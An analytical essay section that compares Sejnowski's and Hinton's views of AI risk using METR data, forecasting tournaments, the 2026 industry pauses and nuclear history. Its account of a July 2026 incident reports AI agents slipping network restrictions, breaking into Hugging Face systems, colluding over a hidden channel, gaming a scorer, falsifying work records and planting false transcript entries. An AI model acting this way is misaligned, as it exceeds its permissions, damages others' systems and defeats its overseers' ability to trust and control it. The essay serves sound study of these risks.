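The judgement about bodies comes from *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023), whose 27 authors include Sejnowski, Bengio and LeCun. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam as a real one does. At the time, no system was close to passing, and no machine could build a nest or forage for berries. The field moves quickly, so the gap may have narrowed in the three years since.

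The first item on the paper's list is "Current LLMs do not have their own agendas", and in the later interview Sejnowski treats AI as a tool for the same reason. That reason would not apply to improved machines that had agendas, so he needs a separate one to think they will be safe. This is more urgent because developers have made most progress on goals and continuity, which let a machine act on its own, and much less on the long childhood that is supposed to make it well behaved.

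### How brains regulate their drives

Sejnowski could reply that brains have regulated drives for hundreds of millions of years, and that engineers can copy the regulation along with the drives. A hungry animal looks for food, eats and stops. Biologists call this kind of balance *homeostasis*, and a machine could have a reward that works the same way:

reward = reduction in the distance from a target level

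If the target for stored energy is 100, going from 60 to 80 earns a reward of 20, while going from 100 to 120 brings a penalty of 20. A machine with this reward has little reason to collect energy without limit, whereas one that earned a point for every extra unit would always have a reason to get more.

He makes only part of this reply. The paper mentions homeostasis and *allostasis* (how the brain and body adjust to stress), but as functions an autonomous machine needs to survive, not as safeguards for people. He comes closer when he discusses upbringing. He compares the extra training that steers models away from offensive answers to the feedback children get from parents and society, especially in adolescence, and notes that the prefrontal cortex matures only in adulthood. This comparison, like his later advice to keep correcting models after their release, supports teaching machines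 good behaviour. He does not argue that controls like the brain's over hunger or fear would restrain an autonomous machine.

The full reply would have serious gaps. Homeostasis protects only the animal itself. A machine that defended its own energy supply would have a reason to resist anyone trying to switch it off, so copying the brain's survival systems could give AI the drive that LeCun and Zador say it lacks. Natural regulation also fails when an animal finds a shortcut to its reward, as people do with addictive drugs. Engineers have a similar problem, *reward hacking*, in which a program earns its reward in a way its makers did not intend.

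### How long agents can work alone

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimates the length of the tasks they can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. It can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

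where t is the expert's time, h is the agent's *time horizon* and k sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. With a horizon of two hours and k at 1, the agent would complete 80% of half-hour tasks but only 20% of eight-hour ones.

METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a 2025 OpenAI model, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, at 16 hours or more. These two estimates can't be used to calculate an exact growth rate, because METR revised its set of tasks between them and considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR also lacks the capacity to measure every new model.

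The horizon measures how long a task takes a human, not how long the agent runs, and most employers would supervise an agent that fails half the time. Even so, these results show that an agent can keep track of a goal through a long series of steps, though not whether it would keep the goal after the task ended.

In a progress report from June 2026, METR (2026) found that agents "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish a hard task or appear to finish it. Sejnowski could accept this as a fault in a tool. Egregious actions to gain long-term power would be closer to what Hinton fears, but METR knew of no agents that had taken them outside artificial scenarios.

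### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' ability to attack software, with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products. The agents were supposed to work separately and without general internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions and broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems and some of Hugging Face's. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards. It called the incident a "warning shot" and said that agents could now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

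Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they were not supposed to have. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those involved were a small minority.

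The agents seem to have spent most of the attack trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than trying to steal answers. Within hours they had found a general way to produce correct answers without doing the work, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. ("Believed" here describes what the agents wrote and acted on, and implies nothing about experience.) OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents kept going for days without improving their scores.

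Impossible tasks seem to have played a large part. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the unauthorised channel during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. This fits the calculation that any shortcut is worth more than an honest attempt that cannot succeed.

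The two companies' accounts come closest to Sejnowski's view. OpenAI said that its models had no malicious intent and were acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Both descriptions may well be right, but the incident shows that a system given a goal can do real damage if it has the means to pursue it, whether or not it has an inner life.

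People also made mistakes, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says an internal team had noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the people who responded to a related security problem in July did not know how serious it was. The company also had a system for monitoring its agents' written reasoning but had not switched it on for these tests. It says the version it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In later trials, giving the model the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT reduced its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

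These results support Sejnowski's claim that engineers can fix what they have engineered. But the company obtained them itself, after the damage was done. Reducing the number of agents that misbehave may also help less than it seems to. Greenblatt's short summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how one agent found a way in and hundreds were using it within hours.

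### Goals that nobody assigned

Some of the agents' behavior does not fit the idea of a tool well. OpenAI found that some of them stopped working out how to complete their own task and instead looked for access and information that might help the group. Hinton's argument predicts subgoals of this kind. Wijk and his co-authors describe agents that risked failing their own task, or agreed to end their run early, to try an experiment that might help the others.

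No one had told the agents to form a group or make sacrifices for it. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication arose from training that allowed agents to work together. It also found that complex cheating increased during one training run, and that the training then rewarded it. Sejnowski is right that someone has to give a network a goal, but training can also give it tendencies that nobody chose or wanted.

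Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Another hesitated because it had no authority to act on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead when a fellow agent sent the word "GO". Sejnowski's trials with GPT-3 had shown that a sentence of priming could change a model's answers. In July agents were priming one another with no person reading the conversation.

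There is little evidence that the agents had lasting goals. An agent that agrees to end its own run doesn't seem to have much of a survival drive. Activity fell sharply during the study period as many runs ended. The agents did look for ways to falsify the records of their work, but Greenblatt reports that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", because their usual target was the scorer.

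However, a project could continue after the agent that began it had stopped. One agent passed its research to another with the same task and a larger budget, and a later group of agents found the channel and adopted one of the first group's working methods. The written record carried the work forward, rather than any agent's memory. This record is a crude substitute for the hippocampus that Sejnowski wants to add, but it was enough to keep an unauthorised project going for days.

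None of the investigation's findings is certain. Wijk and colleagues analysed about 1,300 very long transcripts, relying heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries that the agents had planted, though the researchers saw only small tests. The study mainly covered 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in at OpenAI. The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. What an agent writes while it works is also imperfect evidence of what caused its behaviour.

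### Evidence that would change minds

According to The Decoder, METR now wants companies to systematically record such incidents and investigate the most serious ones to learn what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training produced them. Sejnowski's confidence that such problems can be repaired would look justified if investigators traced most cases to a few training mistakes and the behaviour stopped permanently once developers corrected them.

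Sejnowski would have reason to move towards Hinton's view if an agent kept pursuing an aim after people had cancelled the task, and hid this from them or secured resources to continue. The evidence would be strongest if the agent had its normal safeguards and nobody had prompted it to act as a rebel. The July agents went well beyond their assignments, but their safeguards had been reduced and they were mostly trying to pass a test.

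Hinton would have reason to worry less if highly capable agents reliably stopped when a task was impossible or they lacked permission to go on, and kept doing so as their abilities grew. Researchers could test this in a sealed copy of a real computer network by mixing possible tasks with impossible ones, leaving a forbidden route open and cancelling some tasks halfway through. If no agent misbehaved in n independent runs, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean runs, that limit would be about one in 1,000, so a company that ran a million such tasks could still face up to about 1,000 failures. The calculation holds only if one agent's behaviour does not affect another's, so the researchers would also have to test large groups of communicating agents.

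A similar experiment could test whether regulated drives make a machine safer. Researchers would build two equally skilled agents, one with a reward that grows without limit and one with a target level. They would then compare how much access each acquired beyond what its task required and whether it let people switch it off. If the second agent took only what it needed and accepted shutdown, Sejnowski would have evidence that copying the brain can make machines safer as well as more capable. If it resisted, his plan would need a different safeguard before anyone gave a machine an animal's drives.

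## What forecasts, pauses and the nuclear comparison can show

An agent can do damage without goals of its own, but that doesn't mean AI is likely to wipe out humanity. The survey Sejnowski cites on the size of that risk seems to be the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results appeared in The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*. The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helps to run, held the tournament from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

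### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, biology, climate or extinction in general. Sejnowski's figure of 15 AI experts seems too low, since more than 20 answered a follow-up survey.

Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, described the four stages in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts. Participants gave written reasons as well as numbers throughout.

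Because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers rewarded people for persuasive explanations and for guessing what other participants would forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. For each specific risk, the experts are those who study it.

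| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | about the same |

Sejnowski wrote that the experts' figures were "almost an order of magnitude" higher. That is about right for extinction caused by AI, where the experts' median is eight times as high, but it overstates the gap for catastrophe, where their median is less than six times as high.

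The agreement on natural causes supports his explanation that people fall back on their prior beliefs when they have no data. Both groups of forecasters could use the long record of asteroid strikes and eruptions that geologists and astronomers have compiled. Nuclear war, which he treated as an exception, also fits the explanation. There has been no war since 1945 in which both sides used the bomb, so the history of those years is a poor guide to how many people would survive one.

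The choice of participants may partly explain why the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, a difference that a lack of data doesn't explain. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about extinction. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in such risks. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear war, which suggests that general outlook mattered as well as knowledge of AI.

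The wording of a question about extinction can affect the answer even more than who is asked. The organisers also surveyed members of the public, whose median estimate was 5% when they answered in percentages and about one in 15 million when they answered in odds. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected by the wording, but even a much smaller effect could outweigh the gap between the two groups' estimates.

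### Why the two sides did not agree

Neither group changed the other's views much in four months. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found this hard to reconcile with participants carefully weighing evidence. They thought participants were more likely looking to confirm their existing beliefs, which is easier when their forecasts can't be proved wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were.

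Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, wrote that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions when a few central ones needed more time. Others complained about slow replies and hasty notes from anonymous teammates.

The institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, discuss only AI for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered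 their estimates attributed the change to politicians' and the public's attention to AI after GPT-4, not to anything the sceptics had told them.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Learning the answer would reduce the expected gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Most sceptics thought such a finding very unlikely, but it would raise their median estimate from about 0.1% to 1%. They wanted demonstrations rather than theory. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a partial demonstration, as the agents did not show all those abilities.

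The two groups based their forecasts on different views of how the world works. The sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is very hard. The worried group started from what happened to large mammals after humans reached their continents. Their forecasts over 1,000 years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make most people's lives very bad. One sceptic said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The low forecasts therefore give Sejnowski a stronger case for being cautious about AI than for being unworried.

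### Who foresaw the progress in AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results, including those for three standard AI tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The table shows the average probability each group had given to the result that occurred.

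| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. McCluskey had noticed that many superforecasters thought the recent advances were just another round of hype. That was a reasonable guess given the history of AI, but it was wrong.

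Across all the questions, however, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts may expect more change than superforecasters do, which would make their forecasts more accurate in fast-moving fields and less accurate in slow ones. The typical member of each group failed to beat the crude rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue.

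The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) concludes from recent test results that its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. Superforecasters, however, no longer expect powerful AI later than experts do. In 2022 the median expert expected an advanced system in 2046 and the median superforecaster in 2060. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming such a system arrives before 2100. The later survey used a different and demanding definition, so only the change in which group expects it first means much.

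It is tempting to conclude that the experts are also right about extinction. But a forecast of extinction depends on two separate judgements:

chance of catastrophe = chance of powerful AI × chance of catastrophe if it exists

In the 2023 study, the sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. Dividing each group's estimate of catastrophe by these figures gives the chance of catastrophe if such AI is built, which is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group. These results are approximate because the estimates are medians, but the error is small compared with the gap. If the sceptics became certain that powerful AI was coming, their estimate of catastrophe would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%. Nearly all the disagreement is therefore about what happens once powerful AI exists, which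 the test scores can't settle.

Early arrival matters more, because it leaves less time to prepare and more years at risk before 2100. When the organisers of the 2022 tournament asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction rose from about 0.2% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. So if AI is progressing faster than the superforecasters expected, they have some reason to worry more, but they would still worry far less than the experts.

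The institute also found that participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had correlations close to zero with their views of the long-term risks. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such contests suit this subject badly, because results come slowly and it is hard to find earlier events that stand in for the final one. Even humanity's survival to 2100 would reveal little about whose forecast was better. Someone who put extinction from AI at 3% gave survival a probability of 97%, and someone who put it at 0.38% gave survival 99.6%, so survival would favour the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.03.

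The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next year or two, so Sejnowski can't take much comfort from their lower figures for 2100.

### The pause letter and the pauses of 2026

The open letter that Sejnowski opposed, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, and governments were to impose it if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that other AI research could continue and that companies could keep selling systems they had already released.

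Sejnowski was right that no evil superintelligence would appear within six months. His other objection was that research would continue abroad. The letter's signatories partly addressed this by calling on laboratories everywhere to pause, but they could not make any of them comply.

More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but the laboratories did not pause. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop them, because they were in a "race to the bottom". The institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) listed later developments, including a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law and hearings in the United States Congress. ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, so some of this would probably have happened without the letter.

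In 2026 some of the companies did pause some of their work, for their own reasons. In July, employees called for a slower pace in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned run of such training until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

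On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Coordination on pace, which would mean slowing down together, remained a proposal. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

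OpenAI stopped again later that month, pausing training of its most capable models, along with testing and other work in which they used tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links the decision to an agent that got around its network restrictions on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

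These episodes show that a leading company can pause its most important work at short notice and survive. They also weaken Sejnowski's claim that people can think through the dangers without a moratorium, because OpenAI stopped to repair its safeguards, and thinking about the problem while the agents kept running would not have been enough.

The pauses show much less about whether everyone could stop. Each company chose what to pause and when to start again, and no outside authority could have forced it to continue. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run. While that hold was still in force, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an experimental model, as Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic’s Opus 4.8* (2026) reported. Sejnowski predicted this behaviour, although a single release doesn't show that DeepSeek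 gained from the pause. Anthropic had already acted on similar reasoning in February, when it dropped a promise to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November. This weakens the assumption that China would never discuss the subject. But Trump vowed within days never to "stifle" AI, and by early October the two governments had announced no limit on training and no system of inspection. A binding halt would need an agreed definition of what has to stop, a way to detect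 cheating and a penalty for it. The pauses of 2026 tested none of these, so they are not evidence that such a halt would fail either.

### The bomb and the internet

The control of nuclear weapons, which gives Sejnowski hope for AI, has been slow and incomplete. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and its plan for international control failed the following year. The treaty to stop the spread of the weapons didn't open for signature until 1968, and the world's stockpiles kept growing until the mid-1980s, when they reached about 70,000 warheads. About 12,000 remain. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

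Several features of the technology made even this much control possible, and AI shares only some of them.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A scarce ingredient | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants to make | Partly: the largest models need vast numbers of advanced chips, but anyone with a finished model's weights can copy them |
| Visible tests | Explosions shake the ground and may release radioactive material | Mostly absent: inspectors can find a data centre, but not easily tell what it is computing |
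| Few owners | Nine states | Partly: few companies train the largest models, but some give their weights away |
| Binding treaties | Limits on spread, testing and, for decades, numbers | No treaty limits how powerful a model may be |

The scarcity of advanced chips offers the best hope for controlling AI. Governments could track these chips and inspect the few places that hold enough of them to train the largest models. But this would work only before training. Once a model's weights are public, they can't be counted or locked away as uranium can, and improved methods may let developers build equally capable models with fewer chips.

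The closest parallel to the pauses of 2026 is the history of nuclear testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States soon followed. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on how to verify a ban. The informal pause was fragile, but it didn't prevent a binding agreement on the tests each side could check.

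The bomb's makers also understood their invention better than AI developers understand theirs. According to The Economist, just before the first test the physicist Enrico Fermi offered colleagues a bet on whether the blast would ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe had already calculated that this was almost certainly impossible. No one can make a comparable calculation for a large neural network, because its developers learn much of what it can do only by running it.

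People mostly adapted to the internet after something had gone wrong. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine and disabled several thousand of them, a substantial share of the network at the time. Within weeks the American government had paid for a permanent team to coordinate the response to such attacks. The network recovered, and its users were better prepared the next time. This is a good precedent for chatbots that mislead people, and for any attack by agents that leaves people able to repair the damage. But the fake news and echo chambers that Sejnowski mentions show that people can still be adapting after 30 years.

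Luck helped prevent nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine captain under pressure from American warships apparently considered firing a nuclear torpedo, and another officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, is said to have talked him out of it. In 1983 Soviet satellites indicated that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that it was a false alarm. In both cases people could override the machine or each other, but nobody had designed the system to depend on Arkhipov or Petrov.

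Survival is still some evidence of safety, and a simple formula shows how much. If the risk of nuclear war were the same every year, then

chance of 80 years without one = (1 − yearly risk)⁸⁰

If the yearly risk of nuclear war were 5%, the chance of the record so far would be less than 2%, which is strong evidence that the risk was lower. The chance is 45% for a yearly risk of 1% and 92% for a risk of 0.1%. The record is therefore only about twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%, though the first implies a war about every thousand years and the second about every hundred. AI agents able to work alone for hours have existed for only a year or two, and even a yearly risk of 10% would leave an 81% chance of getting through two years unharmed. The method does not work for extinction, since people can look back only on the years they survived.
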